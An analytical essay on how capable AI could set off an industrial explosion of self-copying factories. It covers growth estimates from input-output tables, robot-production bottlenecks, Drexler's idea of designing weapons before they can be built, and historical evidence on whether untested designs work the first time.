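In an industrial explosion, physical production grows at an accelerating rate once automated factories can build more automated factories. In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar argue that very capable AI would make one possible and that it would probably unfold in three stages.

In the first stage, AI systems direct human workers in physical work. Davidson and Hadshar think the best manual workers produce perhaps two to six times as much as the average, and that good instructions could close much of the gap. Output would also rise as firms became better run and as office workers whose jobs AI had taken over moved to manual work. The total gain might be about tenfold. This estimate looks generous, because faster workers would need more steel, power and machines, which would take years to supply. The gain would also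 happen only once, because there is a limit to how fast people can work.

In the second stage, robots and other machines take over physical work, including making more robots. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the stock could double in about a year if AI labour were abundant but physical technology were no better than today's. They derived this estimate from a couple of rough approaches and call it tentative.

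The third stage is nanotechnology. Smaller objects are quicker to build, so engineers would have a reason to keep shrinking the machines, eventually arriving at something much like Drexler's proposal. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate how fast robots could ultimately double their numbers. Bacteria double in hours, but they may be too simple to build the machines that build everything else. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double in days, and rats in about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that robot doublings might eventually take days or weeks.

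The comparison shows that physical systems with brains can copy themselves that fast, but it is weaker evidence about an industrial economy. Flies and rats eat food that plants and other animals have already made, so their doubling times leave out the slowest part of the supply chain. Evolution also never selected animals for building factories, and engineers might do better. Binder's calculation of ten days to a month is firmer evidence because it includes the energy supply, and it falls in the same range.

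### Estimates from input-output tables

Binder's method for the second stage uses much better data. Governments publish input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. Together with figures on machinery and buildings, they show how much of its own output an industrial economy needs in order to grow.

Suppose, for example, that an economy makes a single product, and that each dollar of yearly output requires 75 cents' worth of machinery, uses up 50 cents of materials and wears out 5 cents' worth of the machinery. If the remaining 45 cents goes into new machinery, the economy grows at 0.45 ÷ 0.75, or 0.6 a year. With continuous compounding, the doubling time is 0.69 divided by the growth rate, or about 14 months.

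A real economy has many products, so tables take the place of the single numbers:

(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x is the list of every industry's output, A gives the materials each industry uses, D the wear on its machinery and buildings, and B its stock of them. I is the identity matrix and g is the growth rate. At one value of g, every industry can expand at the same pace without any running short. This is the fastest growth the economy can sustain, and economists call it the von Neumann growth rate.

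Binder used American data for 2017, covering 398 industries. He replaced every worker with robots and computers but otherwise left production methods as they were. The first part of the series then adds one obstacle after another. The growth rates it reports correspond to these doubling times:

| Assumption, added to those above it | Plants run around the clock with normal stoppages | Plants never stop |
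|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy become more expensive | 12 months | 7 months |
| Construction and delivery take time | 14 months | 9 months |
| People consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

In these figures, each robot costs $30,000. When Binder made both the robots and the computing ten times as expensive, the doubling time with normal stoppages rose from 11 to 18 months, before counting delays and consumption. The result is therefore not very sensitive to the price of technology that nobody has yet built.

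The estimate describes an economy already arranged for growth, with far more machinery and metal production than any country has now. The second part begins with the American economy as it is and holds people's consumption at its present level. Binder tracks energy production because everything else depends on it and it is slow to expand. Energy production first doubles after about four years, then doubles again in roughly half that time. The United States has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, shops and hospitals. Dismantling some of it for reuse would save a few months at most. Existing industry therefore shortens the slow case, as the doubling formula predicts, but by much less than its size suggests.

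A simpler calculation in the same part shows the effect of the logarithm. Total output doubles in about five years if investors put 13 percent of national income into a separate automated sector each year, and in about twelve years if they put in 0.1 percent. Cutting the investment 130-fold makes the wait only about two and a half times as long, so a fairly small country or even a large company could start an industrial explosion if nobody else did.

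All of this assumes that AI can already do every job. Binder says so and thinks current systems are not close. Vasco Grilo, who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), objected that the analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but say very little about how likely it is. He is right, though showing that it is possible is a good part of what the military argument needs. In a shorter essay, *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder answers the related worry that some tasks will be hard to automate. If people still had to do one task in twenty, he writes, workers freed from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. This answer works for tasks that most people can learn, but less well for tasks that only a few thousand specialists can do.

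### Learning by doing

Products usually become cheaper as manufacturers make more of them. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *How quickly could robots scale up?* (2025), takes a 20 percent fall in cost for each doubling of production as a reasonable middle estimate, the same as for solar power. At that rate, making a thousand times as many humanoid robots would cut the cost of each from about $100,000 to $10,000.

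Davidson and Hadshar use the same effect to argue that growth would speed up. If machines cost half as much to make, the same factories can make twice as many, so the growth rate doubles. They expect the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings of the robot stock. If it took three doublings, the first three would take three years in total, the next three 18 months, and the next three nine months. At that pace, growth from the one-kilogram seed would take a little over six years instead of 33, even if no doubling ever took less than about eleven days.

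I would not trust that last figure, and there is a simple reason for doubting it.

Experience builds up across a whole industry, and makers of steel, motors and machine tools already have more than a century of it. A seed that grows from one kilogram to a thousand tonnes would add almost nothing to what they know. Learning would speed up growth mainly after the new factories had outgrown the old ones.

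The products that makers could improve most through production experience also have the least effect on the growth rate. Humanoid robots are new, so their makers could double their total production experience many times in a few years. But robot manufacturing is only 1.4 percent of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy, while construction and machinery together make up more than a third. Even if robots and computers were free, the economy's doubling time would fall by less than a month.

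History gives another reason for caution. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates that the American economy's maximum rate of self-copying has more than halved since 1947, despite decades of learning. Manufacturers replaced workers with machinery over that period, which made the economy richer by raising output per worker but slowed its self-copying by raising the amount of machinery needed for each unit of output.

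With cheap robot labour, manufacturers would have the opposite incentive. They could drop offices and driver's cabs, build equipment that wears out sooner, and return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery. Binder estimates that such changes, using only technology that exists or once existed, would cut the doubling time to between four and eight months. An engineer who replied to the third part estimated a doubling time of about five weeks for a machine shop shrunk to a fifth of normal size, because most industrial processes run faster when everything is smaller. This applies Drexler's scaling argument to ordinary machine tools, although the engineer noted that ovens and electric motors are exceptions.

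### Supply chains and construction delays

Delays matter more as growth gets faster. If machinery can produce its own value a times a year, but each new piece takes τ years to come into use, the growth rate g satisfies

g = a × e^(−gτ)

With a equal to 1 and a delay of six months, the doubling time is about a year. If the machinery were ten times as productive, the doubling time would fall to about three months with the same delay, or 25 days with no delay. Such an economy gains more from building factories faster than from improving the machines in them.

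Binder's readers worry most about chips in the supply chain. One reader of the first part argued that advanced semiconductors are so complex to produce, and the equipment takes so long to deliver, that production might not double every year however much was spent. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the machinery the economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by expanding earlier. He added that he had not studied the matter in detail and that a larger category in the tables might hide a bottleneck. This is a weakness of the method, because an input-output table records how many dollars of equipment a chip factory needs, but not whether only one company in the world knows how to make it.

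In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière (2026) looked for such bottlenecks part by part. They assume that people run the factories and that robots do not yet build robots, so the report describes the years before an industrial explosion. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid robot needs 20 to 40 of them, and current world output would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year. Makers could expand that output substantially, because making reducers requires neither clean rooms nor the extreme precision of chipmaking.

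The other delay is building new factories. In China, a robot factory might take six to nine months to build with unlimited funding, while most Western countries need two years or more. If demand for humanoids surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million.

### Robot production today

Actual production is still far from anything like self-copying. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) counted 5 million industrial robots at work in 2025, 9 percent more than the year before. At that rate the stock doubles in about eight years. Denain and Rivière estimate yearly output for several kinds of robot:

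| Type | Made in 2025 | Time for yearly output to double, 2022–2025 trend |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

The figure for humanoid robots is the least informative. It starts from a tiny base, and most buyers want the robots for research or publicity because the machines cannot yet do much useful work.

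Wartime production is a better guide to what a determined government can do. At the height of the American build-up in the Second World War, tank production grew about 4.5-fold a year and fighter production 2.8-fold, according to Denain and Rivière. At those rates, tank production doubled in less than six months and fighter production in about eight. American industry therefore doubled its output of particular weapons faster than Binder's automated economy would double as a whole, without any self-copying machines. It did this by converting car factories, and a country can convert each factory only once. Automated industry could keep doubling after all the existing factories had been converted.

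### Software

A company can put a new AI model on thousands of computers within hours, and the number of running copies is limited only by the number of computers. Binder estimates that one server with eight advanced chips could replace about 130 full-time workers, assuming a mid-range estimate of the computing needed to match a human brain. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 such chips could do the work of about 1.6 million people as soon as someone installed the program. The estimate of the brain's computing power is uncertain by a factor of ten thousand, so the true number could be far higher or lower. Adding another million workers would require factories to make more chips.

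The same limit applies to weapons. Better software could improve all of a country's existing drones within a day, or attack every computer it can reach, but it could not increase the number of drones. A sudden advance in AI could therefore bring a sudden military gain where machines are already plentiful but held back by poor software. Where missiles, submarines or interceptors are in short supply, the gain would come only as fast as factories could build them.

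## What it means to design a weapon before it can be built

Factories that multiply within weeks still need designs. In chapter 3 of *Engines of Creation*, Drexler expected these to come from design-ahead, which means designing things in detail before the tools to build them exist. Programmers do something mildly similar when they write software for a chip still in development. Drexler expected engineers to design whole families of machines this way.

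### Why Drexler thought it possible

Drexler argued that engineering does not depend on exact prediction. A scientist testing a theory may need a number to six decimal places, but an engineer only needs to know that a part will be strong enough. If a beam must hold 10 tonnes and the calculation could be off by a factor of two, a beam with a calculated strength of 30 tonnes is still safe. Drexler left the same kind of margin in his estimate of a replicator's size.

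Drexler also pointed out that physicists already know the laws that govern ordinary matter, so a person can design a molecular gear without waiting for a discovery. In a passage that the economist Robin Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, Drexler calls such work "exploratory engineering" and describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law". Hanson nonetheless thought that little in *Nanosystems*, Drexler's 1992 technical book, was likely to be very wrong.

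Drexler expected computer simulation to replace many physical trials because the laws involved are already known. This is the weakest part of his case, since knowing an equation doesn't mean we can solve it for a billion atoms. A National Academies report on nanotechnology concluded that the molecular simulations of its day covered too little time and space to predict realistic manufacturing processes. Computers are much faster now, but we can still learn little about a factory with trillions of bearings by simulating one bearing.

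Drexler later wrote, in a passage that the blog Farnam Street reproduces, that to make a whole system predictable, engineers should use well-understood parts, leave generous margins, and divide the system into modules they can calculate and test separately. *Theoretical Applied Science*, an essay defending this kind of work, gives two examples of things it cannot design. Nobody can usefully design a wormhole, because the physics is too new, and nobody in the 1960s could have designed a good long-range weather forecast, because the theory behind it did not exist.

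### Leonardo's gears and his flying machines

Drexler used the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who around 1500 filled notebooks with machines that the workshops of his time could make only poorly or not at all. Leonardo's designs for gears and bearings were sound, and later engineers used much the same arrangements, but his aircraft would not have flown.

Designing a machine before it can be built works when the designer understands how every important part behaves and lacks only the means to make it. Leonardo could design geared machines this way because he could see how gears meshed and feel how much friction a shaft produced, even though he lacked good metal and precise tools. He could not do the same for flight. He knew from birds that flight was possible, but not how to achieve it. Nobody had a theory of lift, and a person's muscles could not power the flapping machines he drew.

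It is hard to know which situation one is in. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic of Drexler, accepts in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that living cells prove molecular machinery is possible. But he points out that cells work on quite different principles from the scaled-down mechanical engineering in Drexler's designs. Drexler might therefore be like Leonardo, who knew from birds that flight was possible but designed the wrong mechanism. However, the aircraft that eventually flew did not flap their wings, so a design that differs from biology may still be a good one.

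Better-informed designers have succeeded. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) notes that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel and that gunpowder could not. The first rocket reached space 41 years later. Arthur C. Clarke described a worldwide relay of three communications satellites about 19 years before it was practical. The essay says that it picked these cases to make its point and that the failures might look much worse.

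But neither man produced anything a factory could have used. Tsiolkovsky had shown that a certain kind of rocket would work, but the engineers who built one still had to design its pumps, engine and guidance. Drexler's military argument requires far more, because a state gains years only from designs complete enough to send to the machines.

### Forecasts, prototypes, stockpiles and nuclear latency

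Design-ahead describes what a given set of tools could make, whenever those tools arrive, while a forecast gives a date. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004), Freitas and Merkle argued for detailed assembler designs and also thought it plausible that someone would develop an assembler within one to two decades. Two decades have passed without one, which counts against the forecast but leaves open whether any particular design would work.

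Designing ahead differs from prototyping, which means building a trial version and finding out what is wrong with it. Someone designing ahead cannot do this, at least not for the complete machine, because the tools to build it do not exist yet. Designing ahead also differs from stockpiling finished weapons, which are ready to use but expensive to build and maintain, and which rivals may be able to count. Designs cannot be used until the weapons are built, but they cost little to keep and are easy to hide, which gives rivals a reason for mistrust.

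Design-ahead more closely resembles nuclear latency. A latent nuclear state has the materials, plants and expertise to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not done so. Japan is the usual example. The production method is decades old, so the main uncertainty is whether the government will decide to use it. With design-ahead, the production method does not exist yet, and no government can decide when the breakthrough will come. After the breakthrough, a state with working assemblers and complete designs but no weapons would be in much the same position as a latent nuclear state.

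Some reserves already exist of weapon designs that could be built now. In *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025), a paper from Los Alamos National Laboratory, Generous, Cook and Pruet write that the United States has developed a broad range of strategic options that it chose not to deploy. They suggest preparing a wide variety of such options in case AI helps an adversary defeat the current deterrent, and they accept that this could set off an arms race.

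### How much time design-ahead saves

A simple model shows when finished designs matter:

time from breakthrough to usable force = remaining design time + testing time + build-up time

Suppose the weapons need 36 months of design and 12 months of testing. If the new factories can then build the force in one month, a state that has done no design work in advance needs 49 months, while a state with complete designs needs 13. If building the force takes 84 months, having complete designs cuts the total only from 132 months to 96.

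| Build-up time | Design work finished before the breakthrough | Remaining design | Testing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | None | 36 months | 12 months | 49 months |
| 1 month | Half | 18 months | 12 months | 31 months |
| 1 month | All | 0 | 12 months | 13 months |
| 84 months | None | 36 months | 12 months | 132 months |
| 84 months | Half | 18 months | 12 months | 114 months |
| 84 months | All | 0 | 12 months | 96 months |

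These figures are illustrative, but the build-up times correspond to cases in the previous section. Machines that double every day would take roughly one month to grow from a kilogram to 10 million tonnes. Eighty-four months allows seven doublings at one a year, a 128-fold increase.

Complete design-ahead saves 36 months whether production is fast or slow, but that is almost three-quarters of the wait when production is fast and only about a quarter when it is slow. Suppose a rival reaches its own breakthrough two years after the leader. With one-month production and finished designs, the leader has had a usable force for 11 months by then. Without the designs, it is still 25 months from having one. If production takes 84 months, the leader is still years from a usable force with or without the designs.

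Today's strategic weapons are slow to build and modify. Construction of the first Columbia-class missile submarine formally began in 2020 and should end in 2031, as Generous and colleagues note, and even modest changes to existing warheads typically take a decade. Having a better design at the start would not have sped up the submarine's construction much.

### Testing becomes the main delay

In the best case in the table, testing takes 12 of the 13 months. A government in a hurry would be tempted to skip some tests, since extra design work would save no more time. If the tests found a fault, and fixing it and retesting took a year, the 13 months would become 25. Whether a new weapon can give a rapid, decisive advantage therefore depends in large part on whether untested designs tend to work.

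How long testing takes depends heavily on the technology. Foresight Institute's *The Spiral of Capability*, a chapter from a 1991 book that Drexler co-wrote, contrasts spaceflight, where trying a new idea could take years or decades, with software, where it took minutes or hours. A weapon that consists mainly of code could be tested in an afternoon if its designers had an accurate copy of the target system.

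For most other weapons, "testing" has to include everything that turns a working machine into a usable force. The American think tank SCSP (2025) lists doctrine, training and sustainment alongside design and testing in its proposals for autonomous systems. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks, including industrial problems, testing requirements, integration with other systems, and the habits of the military services. Finished designs would remove some of the technical bottleneck but little of the others. These delays are those of a large bureaucracy mostly at peace, and a government that believed it was in a race could waive many of them. It would still have to teach people, or other machines, how to fight with the new weapons.

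The model also overestimates the total time, because real programmes overlap their stages by building factories or even weapons before testing ends. With self-copying machines this would be easy, since the stock of general-purpose machinery could grow throughout testing and then switch to making weapons. Overlap saves much less time when testing takes 12 months and production takes one.

### Why competition favours it

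Saving three years in a race is worth a lot of money, and Drexler concluded that competition would make design-ahead certain. As assemblers came closer, companies would want products ready for the first day, and governments would want weapons ready or at least fear that others had them. In a scenario from the Foresight Institute chapter *Policy and Prospects*, strategists in this position keep finding ways for a technologically superior power to strike first, and conclude that defences are possible in principle "but not in time".

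Design work can also bring the breakthrough closer, which the time model leaves out. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* recommends working backward. Engineers describe the machine they want, then a simpler machine that could build it, then something that could build that, until they reach equipment a laboratory already has. Merkle compares the intermediate machines to base camps on a mountain, whose best positions depend on where the summit is. A laboratory that only takes whatever next step looks promising may keep making progress without getting closer to the machine it wants.

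Still, weapons are not certain to be designed ahead. The work costs money now and pays only if the breakthrough comes, and much of it is wasted if the new tools differ from what the designers assumed. For example, an assembler that can perform only three kinds of molecular reaction can't build a design that needs forty. The public record since 1986 suggests that the incentive is weak while the breakthrough looks distant. Drexler has helped launch MSEP.one, open-source software for designing atomically precise machines, but *Drexler's Nanotech Software*, written by someone who attended the launch, leans against putting much effort into using it. Epoch AI finds that almost nobody is working out how hard particular future technologies would be for advanced AI to develop. Interest would probably rise quickly if a general-purpose assembler seemed two years away, and secret programmes may already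 be further along than public work.

### Which weapons engineers could design ahead

Improved versions of known weapons are the easiest to design before they can be built. If engineers want to build an existing aircraft or vehicle from a stronger, lighter material, they already know what it has to do, how it usually fails and how to test it. They could probably finish most of the design in advance if they knew the new material's properties. They would still have to do some redesign, because a vehicle that weighs a fifth as much handles differently.

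New devices made of understood parts are harder to design in advance. Engineers may know how each motor, sensor and computer behaves and still not know how ten thousand of the finished devices would behave together, in bad weather, against an enemy trying to confuse them. Drexler's margins and modules help with the machinery but do less about the enemy, who follows no known law and can look for a condition the designers forgot. Detailed designs are possible, but a careful planner would expect to change them after the first trials.

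Wholly new kinds of weapon, which rely on effects that nobody yet understands, can hardly be designed in advance. Engineers can describe what they want such a weapon to do, as Leonardo could for an aircraft, but it may prove impossible once the science is understood. Nor can they make up for the missing science with safety margins, because they do not know which quantities need them.

This ranking is less of a problem for Drexler than it may appear, because he thought a state could start with improved copies, which are also the designs most likely to be ready.

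Finished designs go out of date, however. A panel page from the Hudson Institute describes adaptation as "becoming the central military competition" in the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, where each side keeps altering its equipment to get round the other's. A drone designed ten years before anyone could build it might meet defences that appeared in year nine. To keep the remaining design time near zero, a state would have to keep revising its designs until it could build them.

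### What automated design adds

Drexler expected machines to take over this work. Nerve signals travel at no more than about 100 metres a second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster, so he thought an artificial engineer might think about a million times faster than a person. Such a system could do a million years of engineering in one year. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to a recent book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives a lower estimate, that machines are likely to think at 10,000 times the human rate or more.

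The difference between the two speed figures hardly affects the time model. At 10,000 times human speed, 36 months of design takes less than three hours, and at a million times it takes about a minute and a half. Either way, the total falls from 49 months to 13 with fast production, and from 132 to 96 with slow production. A millionfold gain in design speed makes the whole programme less than four times as fast with fast production and about 1.4 times as fast with slow production. The claim is better understood as a million years of thinking, since engineering also includes waiting for parts and testing them. Drexler has a partial reply, which is that very small machines move quickly, so some tests of them could take microseconds. A trial of a complete weapon against a realistic target would not speed up nearly as much.

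Automated design helps most where answers are easy to check. Generous and colleagues give the example of searching for new ways to factor large numbers, which could break codes. Half a dozen mathematicians might produce one promising idea a year, at a cost of around a million dollars. AI systems could generate and test a thousand candidate methods in minutes for a few hundred dollars, and 999 failures would not matter because a computer can immediately identify the one that works. The paper puts new methods of identifying undersea vehicles in the same class, which seems optimistic because proving that a detector works would normally require a trial at sea.

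AI can also speed up simulation. The same paper cites FourCastNet, a weather model that runs about 45,000 times faster than traditional methods. But FourCastNet learned from decades of weather records, and engineers have no such records for unbuilt machines.

Fast automated design would also make designing ahead less valuable. If a system can finish the drawings in three hours, a state that did no preparation loses only three hours. It would need the AI before the breakthrough or soon after it, but it would not need stored plans. It could not decide what to build so quickly, particularly if other governments had to agree. Drexler's *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation* (2024) applies the idea of designing ahead to defence for this reason. He argues that once AI makes it possible to build defensive systems and ways of verifying agreements quickly, having worked out the right concepts and plans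 beforehand will matter most. He expects large changes in military forces to take years rather than decades, and possibly only months.

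## Whether untested designs work the first time

If designs are finished and factories are very fast, testing becomes the longest step in producing a new arsenal. The boldest forecasts about nanotechnology allowed almost no time for it. In one, known as the "two-week revolution", people would spend years storing up designs, and the first assembler would then build them and transform the world within two weeks.

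At the growth rate Drexler estimated, production would take only about a day of the two weeks if materials and power held out, leaving nearly 13 days to find and fix whatever went wrong. The prediction is therefore mostly a claim that the designs will work when first built or that engineers can correct them within days.

### Kaehler's reply

Ted Kaehler, a computer scientist who had helped create the programming language Smalltalk, rejected the prediction in a chapter of B. C. Crandall's collection *Nanotechnology* (1996). He compared assemblers with software. Computers copy programs perfectly, but programs still have bugs because the mistakes are in the design. An assembler that put every atom exactly where the plans required would likewise reproduce the designer's mistakes.

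Kaehler also expected early manufacturing processes to introduce errors. CBN's recent experiments support him, since every step in its carbon work sometimes failed. Having both design and manufacturing errors makes a broken machine harder to fix, because an engineer must first find out whether the design is wrong or the assembler built it wrongly. Kaehler thought progress would come from quick cycles of test and repair, as it does in programming.

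He reported a serious counterargument, that engineers have sometimes got very complicated things right without a trial run. Chip designers simulate a new chip in detail before anyone makes it. The wartime gas-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which separated uranium for the atomic bomb, was a huge factory of a kind nobody had run before, and it worked. Kaehler accepted that assemblers would also be more likely to work the first time if engineers used modules like those Drexler recommended and followed design rules, which limit them to arrangements known to be safe.

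Modules help less when a machine needs many of them. If it has 50, and each has a 98 percent chance of working properly with the rest, the machine has about a 36 percent chance of working the first time. At 99.9 percent each, the chance rises to 95 percent. But engineers usually get that sort of confidence from long experience with a part, which they can't have with a module that hasn't been built.

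Engineers have at least once built a machine from very old stored designs. In the nineteenth century, Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers that were workable in theory but, according to the Foresight Institute, needed more precise parts than the manufacturers of his time could make. The Science Museum in London later built one of his calculating engines from the drawings, after correcting some mistakes in them, and had it working in 1991. That is a good result for a design nearly 150 years old, though the builders could see and touch every part that gave trouble.

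How much Kaehler's objection matters depends on how long each round of testing and repair takes. Suppose a new machine starts with 100 faults, and each round removes half of the remaining faults. After seven rounds, fewer than one is left on average. If a round takes a day, the job takes a week, and the two-week revolution is still possible even though hardly anything worked the first time. If a round takes a month, the job takes seven months. The military argument could still hold in that case, since a state needs only to finish well before its rivals, but it might not hold if each round takes a year.

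### The two bombs of the Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, gives some support to both sides. Its engineers first planned to use a gun mechanism, which fires one piece of the material into another, in both uranium and plutonium bombs. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, rates the uranium version as easy to design compared with the rest of the programme. The United States had never tested a complete uranium bomb before it dropped one on Hiroshima in August 1945, and the bomb worked.

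The designers abandoned the plutonium gun in July 1944. Plutonium made in a reactor contains an impurity, plutonium-240, that is practically impossible to remove and can start the chain reaction too early. A gun would bring the pieces together too slowly to avoid this, and the bomb would fizzle. The designers found out how bad the problem was when they measured plutonium from a working reactor that year. Their earlier calculations had used the right physics, but they had no sample of the material the bomb would use.

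The laboratory switched to implosion, in which explosives crush the plutonium inward. Ord calls this method exceptionally difficult and doubts that the project could have finished it in time without three experts, including von Neumann. The laboratory had already considered implosion before it discovered the impurity, but it still needed another year.

Both the implosion bomb and the gun-type bomb worked the first time anyone set off a complete one, which is a better record than one would expect from Kaehler's argument. By then, however, the designers had measured the real materials and spent years testing components. Someone designing weapons for an assembler that does not yet exist is closer to the plutonium team's position in 1943.

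Bad measurements can mislead designers as much as missing ones. Britain and Germany both mismeasured the quality of graphite for nuclear reactors, perhaps because their samples were impure. Ord notes that the Americans later told the British about the mistake, but the Germans never discovered it and had to rely on heavy water, which was very scarce. A library of stored designs could likewise contain a wrong measurement for decades, and a whole family of machines could depend on it.

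Ord also suggests that more foresight might have done harm. If the Americans had understood the plutonium problem from the start, they might have given up on plutonium, which eventually worked very well. People who design weapons before they can be built can also discard a good approach because of an obstacle that a later team would overcome.

### The Oak Ridge plant

The gas-diffusion plant is better evidence for the optimists than the bombs are. By Ord's figures, it took about a quarter of the Manhattan Project's budget, and 89 percent of that went into construction, so the government had to commit most of the money before it could see the plant run.

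But the United States also worked on electromagnetic separation, thermal diffusion and centrifuges, because nobody knew which method would succeed. American engineers gave up on the centrifuge after practical difficulties. Small teams got it working after the war with fairly minor changes, and it proved about 50 times more efficient than the alternatives. Thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium to weapons grade, so it was useful only for supplying partly enriched uranium to the other plants. Across all four methods, the record of untested designs at this scale looks mixed.

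A diffusion plant was also more likely to succeed because it repeats much the same step over and over, so engineers could learn a great deal about the whole plant from a few stages. Most weapons lack this repetition. An aircraft has one set of wings, for example, and engineers can't learn how they will perform by testing the landing gear.

### First-time success in computer chips

Chip simulation has become far more powerful since the 1990s. Industry surveys usually measure design results by first-silicon success, which means that the first manufactured version of a chip can go into production without a redesign. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study*, Siemens EDA, which sells chip-design software, found that most respondents on custom chip projects needed several attempts and only 5 percent reported first-silicon success, down from 14.4 percent in 2024.

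The rate had been falling for some time. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, who leads the survey, puts the historical figure at around 30 percent, followed by 24 percent and then 14 percent. The organisers changed how they recruited participants in 2024, so the drop from 14.4 to 5 percent is a fairer comparison than the longer trend. Siemens EDA also had only 320 participants on custom chip projects, so 5 percent is about 16 people, and many of the participants worked on processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to design.

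Even so, these numbers are discouraging for design-ahead. Chip designers have nearly everything Drexler asked for. They know how transistors behave, follow strict design rules, reuse modules and spend about half of each project verifying the design before manufacture. According to *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study*, a finished chip can still fail when hardware, software, power and workload interact in real use, even if every block is correct, every formal check passes and the software starts up properly in a simulator. A new weapon would have the same problem, and an enemy would also be looking for ways to cause such failures.

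The 5 percent figure overstates the difficulty in one respect, because a first chip that fails the survey's test may still do most of what its designers wanted, and a government in a hurry might accept it. The figure also depends on how much checking companies choose to do before they manufacture. If another attempt cost almost nothing and took an hour, they would sensibly check less, fail more often and still finish sooner.

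Cheap production would give a state another option, which is to build many different designs at once and keep whichever works. The table shows the chance that at least one succeeds, if the designs fail independently of one another:

| Chance that each design works | 3 designs | 10 designs | 30 designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 14 percent | 40 percent | 79 percent |
| 30 percent | 66 percent | 97 percent | Over 99.9 percent |

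This is roughly what the United States did with uranium separation. It works well when the designs differ in ways that affect whether they succeed, but thirty versions of the plutonium gun would all have failed for the same reason. Designs made ahead of time are especially likely to share a fault, because they all depend on the same guesses about future tools. A state would also have to test all thirty to find out which one worked.

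### Military aircraft

The T-7A, a training jet that Boeing is developing for the US Air Force, was supposed to show what digital design could do. Suppliers make and pre-drill parts from precise computer models, so workers don't have to drill tens of thousands of holes by hand during assembly. Boeing told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, that the method had cut assembly hours by 80 percent on the test aircraft. The problems described in GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer* (2023) come from the pilot and the airflow around the aircraft, which the designers could not specify as they could the parts.

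When the aircraft flew slowly with its nose at a steep angle to the airflow, air moved across it in ways the engineers had not expected and made the wings move. An engineer on the programme told GAO that neither wind tunnels nor computer models predict this kind of flight well. The engineers hoped to solve the problem in software, without changing the aircraft. Air Force specialists expected the flight software to need five or six more versions at about six months each, or two and a half to three years in total.

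The ejection system had a worse problem. An explosive cord shatters the canopy before the seat leaves the aircraft, and early tests showed that the blast could give the pilot a concussion in more than 20 percent of escapes, against a limit of 5 percent. The designers had coiled the cord directly above the pilot's head to stop large pieces of canopy from hitting the pilot. They had little data on brain injuries from blasts in enclosed spaces, so no simulation could have been very reliable. The repair was simple, because using less explosive reduced the pressure considerably, but it took a test to show that a repair was needed.

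In 2023 the programme needed at least seven more ejection tests. At the planned rate of one every three months, they would take 21 months. The previous gap between tests had been 15 months, and at that rate they would take almost nine years. Much of the 15 months was spent analysing results and arguing with Boeing about how to apply the safety standards.

The early prototypes also proved less useful than the Air Force had hoped. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in February 2025 that evaluators could not use hundreds of hours of prototype flights because the design had changed so much since those flights. The aircraft was originally planned to be in service in 2017. The Air Force approved production in April 2026, but most of the developmental testing will continue until April 2028, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to ‘struggle’ with key weapons development timelines*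 (2026).

GAO has also tried to estimate the cost of building weapons before testing ends. In 2018 it found that the F-35 fighter programme needed an extra $1.4 billion to refit aircraft built before full testing. The Air Force plans to start producing new engines for the B-52 bomber with little or no flight testing. It accepted the added risk in 2023, and the programme's costs have since risen by about $3 billion, according to GAO's *Air Force Actions Needed to Improve Major Modernization and Sustainment Efforts* (2026). The audit does not attribute the whole increase to that decision.

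Suppliers produced nearly 10,000 units of the first two versions of an augmented-reality headset for US Army soldiers. The headsets fell short of what soldiers needed, and most will go into storage, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026). Faster production would not have prevented this, because the headsets themselves were unsuitable.

Despite these cases, a state in a race might still be right to build first and test later. The F-35 refit bill is small compared with the $250 billion overrun in the programme's original development, and the aircraft did enter service. With nanofactories, rebuilding a faulty force might take days and cost little more than the raw materials. But the state would have to find the fault before it used the weapons in a war.

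GAO's job is also to look for problems, so its reports overrepresent programmes that went badly. A wartime government could quickly overrule a contractor and might accept an ejection seat that injured one pilot in five. An uncrewed aircraft would not need the seat, but it would still meet the same unexpected airflow. This suggests that removing the pilot and the administrative delays would shorten testing a great deal but not eliminate it.

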